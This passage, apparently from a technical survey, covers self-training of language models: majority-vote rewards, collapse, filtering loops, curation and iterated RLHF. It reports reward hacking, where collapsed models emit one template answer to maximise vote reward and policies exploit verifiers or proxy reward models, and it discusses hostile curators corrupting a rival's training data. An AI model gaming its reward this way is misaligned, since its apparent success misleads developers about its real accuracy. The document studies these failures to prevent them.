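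Voting and probability can also select different answers. Suppose ten derivations, each with a probability of 5%, lead to the answer 7, and one derivation with a probability of 20% leads to 9. Voting selects 7, even though the most probable single output gives 9.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues show that majority-vote training *sharpens* the model, meaning that it concentrates probability on answers the model already favours. Let p be the majority answer's share of the outputs to one question. Every output with that answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so a full update, meaning the exponential reweighting described earlier with b = 1/β, gives

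$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds by e, whether or not the answer is correct. A share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

A real training step covers only part of the distance to the full update. The theorem still guarantees that the share tends to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, in which the model's most probable answer takes over whether or not it is right. Most of He and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, which makes the factor infinite, so the learning rate determined the pace.

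Using the log-probability of the whole output as the reward sharpens the distribution slightly differently, because a full update raises each output's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1, one update changes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The most likely output reaches 0.61 after two updates and 0.83 after three. Sharpening starts slowly when the most likely output has only a small lead, and outputs with exactly equal probabilities stay equal.

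The theorem implies a ceiling for a set of questions. Suppose the most common answer is right on 60% of the questions, and half of the outputs for those questions are correct. On the other 40% of questions, the most common answer is wrong and makes up 40% of the outputs, while a quarter of the outputs are correct.

| Full updates (β = 1) | Correct outputs, right majority | Correct outputs, wrong majority | Overall accuracy |
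|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Accuracy approaches the starting model's majority-vote score, which is the share of questions its majority answer gets right. The average covariance between the vote and the truth starts at 0.11 and shrinks towards zero as the outputs to each question converge. Once they all agree, the *generation-verification gap*, the advantage of selecting among outputs over picking one at random, has also closed.

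The limit can be below the starting accuracy if voting does worse than a single attempt, but voting usually does better. So the theorem normally predicts that accuracy will rise and then plateau.

### Early parity, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on others. Each run's peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy. The runs on the MATH training set and on old AIME problems matched the peak accuracy of training with true labels.

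On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance of the run with true labels, and then collapsed. Each step used 16 questions, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, well before the end of the first pass through the data. Training on MATH also collapsed if it continued for more than two passes.

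He and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Majority-vote training matched or beat training with true labels early on. The vote reward then kept rising while accuracy on three held-out competitions fell. They varied four settings (sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and outputs per question) for all five rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually degraded. (Self-certainty was the steadiest, but it also improved the model least.) Some of the settings made a large difference to the timing under majority voting:

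- With 32 outputs per question, the run collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted the whole pass of about 270 steps.
- Updating on one question at a time, instead of on the whole batch of 64, led to collapse within 20 steps, because the policy had moved on from the outputs and votes it was still learning from.
- A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

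Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse until around step 1,000, after roughly four passes through the data. Sampling more outputs per question makes the vote a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, but it also sharpens the model's output distribution faster.

None of this matches the predicted plateau. In the example above, *reward accuracy*, the share of outputs whose vote reward matches the true one, would settle at 60%. In the later runs that He and colleagues used to compare models, it fell below 1%. For it to fall that low, nearly every output must agree on a wrong answer, since most scattered wrong answers would correctly earn 0.

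### What turns the plateau into a fall

**Unstable majorities.** The theorem assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes. To test this, He and colleagues trained on four problems one at a time, with 1,024 outputs each. The majority answer never changed, and on one problem its share rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps. With 8 outputs, the vote is much noisier. For example, if a question has two possible answers and 55% of outputs are correct, a vote of nine outputs picks the wrong answer 38% of the time. Training on a few such wrong votes could make the wrong answer the majority. But noise can also turn a wrong majority into a right one, so it should not by itself push accuracy towards zero on nearly every question.

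More votes reduce this noise, but they also make the model's most likely answer more likely to win when it is wrong. When there are two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows that a vote of m outputs misses the model's most likely answer with probability at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the share of correct outputs. If ρ is 0.4, a vote of 33 outputs selects the correct answer about 12% of the time, and a vote of 65 does so about 5% of the time.

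The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can improve its answers to others. He et al. report that two models trained with TTRL scored 48.9% and 68.1% on single attempts, while majority votes over 1,024 outputs from the untrained models scored 37.3% and 50.8%. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those that *TTRL* gives for AMC, an easier competition.) If the questions had no effect on one another, stable majorities would have kept the trained models at or below the voting scores.

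To isolate the effect of a single problem, He et al. trained on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of them. On the other 22, training just made the model more certain of its initial answer. Yet when they trained separately on six problems where the highest-reward output was mostly wrong, the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right.

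Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs of a collapsed model and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Giving the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward, because every output then matches the majority vote. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped suddenly when the model collapsed.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) supports this explanation. After majority-vote training collapsed on mathematics, the models' scores stayed about the same on programming and general-knowledge tests, which don't depend on a boxed final answer. The collapse had mainly damaged the final answer and left the reasoning mostly structured, unlike the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Collapse under self-certainty and entropy rewards lowered these scores too, so template answers can't fully explain what happened with those rewards.

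Hard questions may be more vulnerable to a template answer because the other answers to them are more scattered, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the template has a share s of the outputs to every question, and the leading answer would have a share m without it. The template wins the vote once s exceeds m/(1 + m), which is 14% on questions with scattered answers, where m is 0.166, and 44% where m is 0.8. Training then reinforces the template on the hard questions where it wins, and the shared parameters can carry it over to easier ones.

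Two experiments with fixed labels help separate the causes of collapse. Shafayat et al. took the votes once, from the starting model, and then trained on fresh outputs. Training was much more stable than when votes were retaken at every step, and the model performed about as well. A template answer gets little reward under fixed labels because it matches few of them. The other experiment, by He et al., fixed the outputs as well as the labels, making 1,024 updates on one batch of outputs to 1,024 questions. The vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on the three held-out competitions fell to zero. Collapse therefore doesn't require labels that change during training, although reusing stale outputs so heavily could have caused this one.

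On this evidence, template answers are the best-supported cause of the fall under majority voting, and updating the labels with the policy lets them spread.

### Why small sets of questions are safer

He and colleagues also varied the number of training questions from 32 to 16,384, training for 600 steps with 32 questions per step in each run. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did.

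The stable runs repeated their questions most. With 32 questions, the model saw each one 600 times, compared with about 38 times for 512 questions. Shafayat and colleagues attribute the stability to how soon the model's outputs for each question agree when the set is small. GRPO-style updates then have nothing left to reinforce, and training nearly stops. A large set still contains questions on which the outputs disagree, and training on each of them pushes the model further towards agreement.

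He and colleagues then chose 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, usually with more than 40% of the outputs giving that answer. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The model can't have learned the correct answers from those labels, but it may have gained partly by learning to present answers in the expected format, as with the random rewards described earlier. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the votes were informative.

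A small set doesn't protect every model. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports final results for five models on six benchmarks. TTRL collapsed in 3 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations, and RENT, which uses an entropy reward, collapsed in 11. Two of TTRL's three collapses were on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, and both models had started below 1%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, though this drop wasn't marked as a collapse.

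The paper's own method makes smaller updates when the vote is split and replays old outputs if a settled answer later changes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations, and in the MMLU-Pro case it raised the score to 45.3%. It still collapsed in both AIME 2025 cases. A split vote can be a sign that a label is unreliable, but voting can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

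### What the theoretical guarantees promise

Some theory appears to contradict these collapses. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop whose reward is the log-probability of the whole response, with the reference policy reset each round. They conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. Their guarantee concerns the model's favourite response, the one that the model itself finds most probable. Let F_T be the share of prompts on which, after T rounds, the model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less. Then

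$$F_T\lesssim\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and the assumptions below define c and γ. κ₀ is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the starting model's probability for its most likely response. It is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many responses. If every prompt's most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, κ₀ is about 38,000. The symbol ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

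The theorem guarantees only that the model will be confident in its answers, whether or not they are correct. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every prompt with near certainty would satisfy it. The same training run can therefore produce both the guaranteed "improvement" and the observed collapse.

Three assumptions make the promise possible:

1. The set of policies the model can represent includes the exact optimum of each update. The model can then sharpen every prompt as intended, without the side effects on other prompts that shared parameters can cause.
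2. The favourite response has a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round.
3. The favourite leads its nearest rival by a log-probability margin of at least γ, again on every prompt in every round.

The second assumption also weakens the claim about poor starting models. Because c covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so B_T is never larger than A. Extra rounds can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two, up to the hidden constants and logarithms. The single-round result is more informative. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which the favourite response still has a probability of 50% or less is at least of the order of √(κ₀/n), so a round needs many more than κ₀ examples to sharpen the model reliably.

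Huang, Block and colleagues had earlier formalized sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025). They treat the model as a verifier of its own outputs and ask how many samples it takes to concentrate probability on the outputs it scores highest. Sharpening saves computation because a single attempt can then produce what previously took many samples and a selection step. How good those outputs are depends on the quality of the model's scores, which the theory takes as given. As Fu and colleagues note, the analysis also covers only a single round, so it doesn't cover a reward that changes with the policy.

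### Using the collapse to compare models

Some models train much longer than others before failing. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept its reward accuracy above 80%. Larger models didn't always last longer, as Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B.

He et al. propose the *Model Collapse Step*, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true labels. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more, and the collapse step predicted gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed between steps 14 and 195. The researchers estimate that testing all seven models took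 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

A developer needs the answers to the training questions to compute reward accuracy, because the paper defines it by comparing each vote reward with the true one. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the test needs no true labels. Seven models are also a small sample, so the test is better suited to ruling out weak candidates than to choosing between close ones.

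### Asking the model to check its answers

In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. An expression can take a long search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. He et al. trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 of these puzzles, using each model's own verdict on an expression as the reward.

This worked much better than trajectory-level entropy. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the verifier, but recovered and settled above 50% while the true reward kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

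He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a verdict is right. The model still produces the verdict, though, and can make errors that a calculator would not. The result is encouraging for tasks where checking is much easier than solving, but it comes from a single puzzle that a short program can check perfectly.

### When to use an intrinsic reward, and for how long

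An intrinsic reward makes most sense when no program or answer key can score the outputs and majority voting is clearly more accurate than a single attempt. A developer can measure this difference in accuracy before training by labelling about 200 questions. If single attempts are right 45% of the time and the majority vote is right 60% of the time, sharpening could raise single-attempt accuracy by about 15 points, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. Learning across questions may add more, but the developer shouldn't rely on it.

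If the developer can sample 32 outputs for every question in deployment, voting with the untrained model already gives most of the benefit of training. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on the test questions improved the 32-output vote only slightly. The main advantage of training is that a single output can then do nearly as well as a vote.

Majority voting is the safest default among the five rewards. Training until the outputs agree is usually reasonable when adapting a model to a fixed set of up to about 100 questions, unless the model's initial accuracy is near zero. For a larger set, the evidence favours taking the votes once from the starting model and keeping only the questions with the clearest majorities. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by vote frequency alone, it was still stable after three passes and did about as well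 as a model trained with true labels on the full set.

Without these precautions, a run on fresh questions should be short. In one study, accuracy on DAPO peaked about halfway through the first pass, and even the best settings in the other lasted only about four passes. Shafayat and colleagues located the peak using labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and the checkpoint they selected this way was close to the best on every other test. A developer who can label that many questions can keep training while accuracy on them rises, but should otherwise stop within the first half-pass.

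## Filtering the model's outputs and retraining on them

Majority-vote training was more stable when the labels were taken once, from the starting model. This is an old idea in machine learning. A *teacher* model labels a large set of examples, and a *student* model learns from these *pseudo-labels*. The update uses no reward, so the developer shapes the student only by choosing its training data. This makes the filter important and omissions harmful, because a model soon stops producing whatever its training data leave out.

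### How a student can beat its teacher

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out when a student classifier can be more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learns from. Two images count as neighbours if small changes, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical. The student is trained to fit the pseudo-labels and to give neighbours the same label. If a group of wrongly labelled images has enough correctly labelled neighbours, the student meets these two goals better by giving the group the correct label than by copying the wrong one.

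The theorem needs fewer than a third of the labels in every class to be wrong. It also needs every small group of images within a class to have a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. If c is the smaller of this expansion factor and 1 divided by the worst class's error rate, then

$$\text{student error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where μ is the share of images that a small change can turn into another class. One of their example distributions has an expansion factor of 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class. A teacher that is wrong on 16% of every class then produces a student that is wrong on at most 6.4%, plus 2.4μ. With two equally common classes and a small μ, the student can become the next teacher, and over many rounds the bound falls towards 4μ. So even this favourable loop levels off where the classes overlap.

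The guarantee fails if the wrong labels have few correct neighbours, as when the teacher mislabels a whole isolated subtype. It also applies to the best possible student, which real training only approximates. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a more modest guarantee for linear classifiers. Under certain assumptions, adding pseudo-labelled data doesn't make the classifier worse than it was after training on the labelled data alone.

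### Why unfiltered retraining loses information

Language models also write the outputs they learn from, so they can lose whole kinds of output as well as learn wrong labels. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that repeated training on unfiltered outputs makes the rare parts of the original data disappear. This is called *model collapse*, and random sampling alone can cause it. A batch of 100 outputs can easily miss a form that makes up 1% of what the model produces, as with output C earlier, and a model that reproduces the batch exactly will never produce that form again.

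Sampling errors also build up. Suppose a model estimates an average from n real observations with variance σ², then generates n new observations, refits and repeats. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a fresh error with variance σ²/n, so after 20 rounds the variance of the estimate is 21 times what it was at the start. If the model instead refits to all the data so far, batch j makes up only 1/j of the pool, and the variance is

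$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

It never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, even though real data make up less than 5% of the pool after 20 rounds. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) makes the general case for accumulating data.

Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the model better than it was at the start or make generated data harmless. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dohmatob and colleagues later found that even a small share of generated data can hurt performance. The two findings are compatible, because a bounded error can still be larger than it would be with real data alone. They can sound contradictory partly because researchers have no agreed definition of collapse, as Yi and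 colleagues note.

### How accurate the filter has to be

To improve on its starting point, the loop needs new information, and a filter can supply it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good the filter must be when every question has two possible answers and a linear classifier trains on unlimited filtered examples. The classifier becomes perfect if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

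$$p^*=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above.

It follows from the odds formula for filtering that p* is the share of wrong labels in the original set at which half of the kept labels are correct. It is 50% without a filter and 80% for a verifier that keeps 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. If 75% of the original labels are wrong, this verifier produces a set that is 57% correct, and the classifier still becomes perfect because it can't memorise individual errors and so learns the majority label. A language model that reproduced the same set exactly would be right only 57% of the time.

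Feng and colleagues trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values on 20.2% of problems. When they searched for 50 likely answers to each problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model's top-ranked answer was right only 19.2% of the time. New models trained on 10 million unfiltered outputs did worse than the original, but training on outputs selected by a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy.

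Retraining on the outputs of poor filters also improved the model. Among filters that kept every correct output and some wrong ones, the new model matched the original at a p* of about 0.65. Such a filter accepts 54% of wrong outputs, so only about 32% of the outputs it keeps are correct. The theory predicts that this turning point is at 0.80, the original model's error rate, so it was too pessimistic here.

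A stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter. In a second experiment, Llama-2 learned to summarise news from an eighth of the training set and then summarised every article in the full set. Choosing the summaries closest to the human-written ones worked best, and training on the best eighth produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. Selecting by Llama-2's own confidence also produced useful training data, but selecting with Llama-3, which writes better summaries, did no better than selecting at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn, and that the additional articles bring in new information. A filter's p* on the generator's own outputs predicted these results better than the filter's skill at the task. With enough labels, a developer can measure p* before training.

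### Where repeated filtering ends up

Yi and colleagues studied many rounds of filtering and retraining with a biased verifier. In their setup, each output is a number that depends on some inputs, and the verifier accepts outputs that are close enough to its prediction. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's predictions, whether or not they are correct, and it converges faster if the verifier is stricter.

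Suppose the true value is 0, the model's estimate starts at 2, the verifier's estimate is −1, and each round removes a fifth of the distance between the two estimates. After five rounds the model's estimate is almost exactly 0. It then moves past 0 and settles at −1, which is still closer to the true value than where it started. If the verifier's estimate were −3, the model would also improve for two rounds but would end up worse than at the start.

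One experiment began with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. Each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of images for each digit, and the generator was retrained on them. After 40 rounds, the generator's best score on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Retraining without filtering made the generator much worse, and weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline. The improvement shows how well a verifier can pass information to a generator, but this verifier was trained on 120 times as much real data.

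### Curation raises reward and reduces variety

People also filter outputs when they choose their favourite of several images and the developer trains the next model on the favourites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop. The model draws K outputs, and a person picks output y with probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, where r is the person's reward. If the new model reproduces the picked outputs exactly, then

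$$E_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ge E_t[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

The average of e^r therefore rises every round until all outputs have the same reward. The average of r rises as well, because a higher reward always makes an output more likely to be picked.

When K is large, t rounds match the earlier exponential reweighting with b = t, so in the limit only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions. With a pass/fail reward, every kind of correct answer would in theory remain, except those lost through sampling. With a graded reward, small differences in reward become large differences in frequency. If two good answers start out equally common and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first is about 148 times as common as the second after 50 rounds.

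Including real data in every training set prevents this. Suppose people prefer style A to style B by one unit of reward, the real data contain equal amounts of both, and K is large.

| Share of real data in each round | Long-run share of style B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 33% | 23% |
| 67% | 40% |

A little real data keeps B from disappearing, but keeping B common takes a lot of real data. Ferbach and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's KL divergence from the retained data. The limit applies only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set. If they make up 20%, the limit is 1.39 nats with K = 4 and 0.29 nats with K = 2. The retained data can also be samples from the starting model, so the limit doesn't require human-written text.

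Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining on unfiltered outputs can be stable, but their proof only covered cases where generated data made up less than a third of the total. Ferbach and colleagues extended the result to any share below 100%, provided the model family can fit the real data closely enough.

Their experiments with small images show that a reward can unintentionally reduce variety. Each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled most confidently. The reward wasn't defined in terms of any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

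### When curation backfires

All this assumes that the curators' preferences match the true reward. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. Let a share φ of curators follow a hostile reward h while the rest follow r. For large K, their analysis gives

$$E_{t+1}[e^{r}]-E_t[e^{r}]=(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{E_t[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e^{r},e^{h})}{E_t[e^{h}]}$$

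Hostile curators do no harm if their choices correlate positively with the true reward. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, but honest curators can still outweigh them. For example, suppose half the outputs are initially good, honest curators prefer good outputs by one unit of reward, and hostile curators have the opposite preference. If less than about 27% of curators are hostile, all outputs eventually become good. If 40% are hostile, the share of good outputs settles at 72%.

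Wei and Zhang also prove a bound for loops that retain real data, but it doesn't guarantee improvement when the covariance is negative. Real data still limits the damage because the hostile curators can't remove it from the training set.

Even honest curation can backfire when models train on one another's outputs, as happens when developers collect training data from the web. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators in parallel, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Adding 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images per round raised its reward when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger.

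Conflicting preferences are one cause. The other is feedback, which can reverse the effect even when the curated data point in the right direction. Suppose extra curation directly raises a text model's clarity by 1 and lowers its level of detail by 1.5. An image model learns from the less detailed captions, and the text model learns from its images in turn, losing 0.9 of clarity for each unit of detail lost. The net change in clarity is 1 − 1.35 = −0.35. (Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, but its feedback is so strong that the loop would diverge instead of settling.)

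If both models' training sets contain enough real data, the pair provably settles. The final reward then differs from that of training on real data alone by at most a constant times the share of generated data.

### The generation-verification gap

If no person or stronger model is available to filter the outputs, the model can filter them itself. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps using the *generation-verification gap*, which is the average true reward after filtering minus the average before. For a single prompt, Russo's covariance formula for success conditioning gives the size of this gap, so a gap of zero means that the filter doesn't favor good outputs over bad ones on average. The *relative gap* divides each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% is a gap of 10 points and a relative gap of 25%.

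Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. The models labelled their own answers correct or incorrect, scored them after reasoning, or compared them in pairs. In mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one. For larger models that reasoned before scoring, the relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

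The accuracy gain from filtering depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it was below 1 percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking should be easy, only the largest models benefited. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2's accuracy on these puzzles from 8.8% to 25.8%.

Repeating the loop on school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models became more likely to solve a question within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. If the model's errors as a judge were random, the gap would vanish only as accuracy approached 100%. Here it vanished while some questions were becoming harder to solve, which suggests that the model couldn't recognise the remaining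 errors, like the always-accepted errors in the three-type example. Part of the first-round improvement came from better formatting.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, fitted a curve to this levelling-off. They measure how uncertain the model is about a typical answer (the solver) and about the best answer it selects for itself (the verifier). Both uncertainties fall in proportion to how far the gap between them is from its final value, and the solver's falls faster. The solver's total improvement is then

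$$\frac{G_0-G_\infty}{1-\beta/\alpha}$$

where G₀ and G_∞ are the initial and final gaps, and α and β are the rates at which the solver and verifier improve. If the verifier doesn't improve at all, the solver gains only the part of the gap that closes. If it improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice as much.

Over ten rounds with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, an exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation in the model's uncertainty. Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The exponential shape fits the earlier saturation result, since a loop that closes half the remaining gap each round has closed 87.5% of the original gap after three rounds. But the curve doesn't describe accuracy, and the collapses under majority voting showed that a model can become more certain while its accuracy falls.

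Sun and colleagues also mixed in a limited number of answers from a stronger model, either all in the first round, all in the eighth, or spread evenly across rounds. They conclude that the timing matters little, which holds for Phi-4-mini, where the results differed by less than a point. But a small Llama model scored 49.2% on MATH without the extra answers, 51.3% when they were added late and 53.5% when they were added early, so adding them early roughly doubled the gain. On easier problems, the extra answers slightly lowered the Llama model's accuracy.

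More recent work qualifies the result on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts and tested them throughout training. All of them learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and they kept the ability to recognise answers longer than the ability to produce them when training moved on to unrelated facts. There is therefore a gap between recognising and producing answers for facts a model has partly learned or partly forgotten.

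Filtering may not close this gap. Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to judge answers supplied to them, whereas a self-training loop can keep only answers that the model generates. When they replaced a fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones as correct. A model used as its own filter could therefore let outdated facts back into the training data.

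### Choosing the data for each round

**Acceptance threshold.** A stricter threshold usually makes the kept set more accurate but can leave the hardest prompts with no kept answers. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, 16 samples have a 56% chance of including a correct answer. If the filter accepts only 30% of correct answers, the chance of keeping at least one falls to 21%. A developer can label a sample of outputs, compare the accuracy of the kept set at several thresholds, and use the loosest one that is not clearly worse than the best. Song and colleagues found that the best threshold for a given verification method was similar across most models, so a small model can help set it for a large one, but they warn against reusing it on another task. Combining two different checks can work better than tightening one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, two of the verification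 methods had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points alone, and 7.7 points when an output had to pass both.

More data can't make up for a weak verifier. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a model trained on examples selected by a weak verifier did better with about 10,000 examples than with more.

Correct human-written solutions are worth including in every round because they preserve variety without teaching errors. Unfiltered samples from the starting model are a poorer substitute. If they make up 20% of each training set and 40% of them are correct, a model that reproduces its training data can't exceed 88% accuracy, even if the rest of the data is all correct. Filtering the samples first avoids much of this loss in accuracy, but it also removes some of the variety they were meant to preserve.

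Training only on outputs from the latest round lets sampling errors build up over successive rounds. Keeping the outputs from every round slows learning, because after ten equal batches the newest makes up only a tenth of the pool and most of the rest comes from weaker versions of the policy. A reasonable compromise is to train mainly on new outputs and keep older accepted ones for prompts where the current policy no longer produces an accepted output.

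**Diversity.** Easy prompts dominate the training set unless the developer limits how many outputs each one contributes. With 16 samples per prompt and a perfect filter, a prompt with 90% accuracy supplies nine times as many examples as one with 10% accuracy. A limit of two per prompt reduces this ratio to about 1.5. Yi and colleagues similarly selected the best images separately for each digit. The developer can also fill each prompt's limit with solutions that use different methods. When people or a reward model choose the best outputs, giving them fewer candidates also helps preserve diversity because the selection is weaker.

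## Renewing the reward signal between rounds

If a filtering loop keeps the same filter, later rounds only optimize the policy further against that filter, even if the thresholds and data mix change every round. To keep improving the policy, the loop needs new information about the true reward of the outputs the policy produces now.

### What a further round has to learn

In the A/B/C example, a second round at b = 1 on the same proxy lowers the true reward from 0.62 to 0.54. If the developer first labels 200 fresh outputs, about eight of them will be the harmful output C, which is enough for the developer to learn that C is worth −2. A second round of the same strength on the corrected proxy then raises the true reward to 0.87.

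If those 200 labels had gone to outputs from the starting policy, only about two would have been for C. Fresh comparisons therefore help mainly by covering new kinds of output, since adding more comparisons increases the achievable gain very slowly.

The labels also need to come from a source other than the old reward model. If that model grades the fresh outputs and a new reward model is trained on those grades, the new one will also rank C first.

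### Fresh comparisons over four rounds

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. Bai and colleagues used this method in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where there was little data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested which parts of one round should carry over to the next.

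The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

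In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original checkpoint still had a positive gold reward at that distance. Gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

| Carried into the next round | Options tested | Outcome |
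|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds, a fixed-size sample, or the latest round | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The latest, an average of all, or the minimum score | Little advantage over the latest at 70 million parameters; averages and minimums improved markedly at 160 million |
| Policy | The original checkpoint, a blend, or the latest | The original was the most robust; the latest failed |

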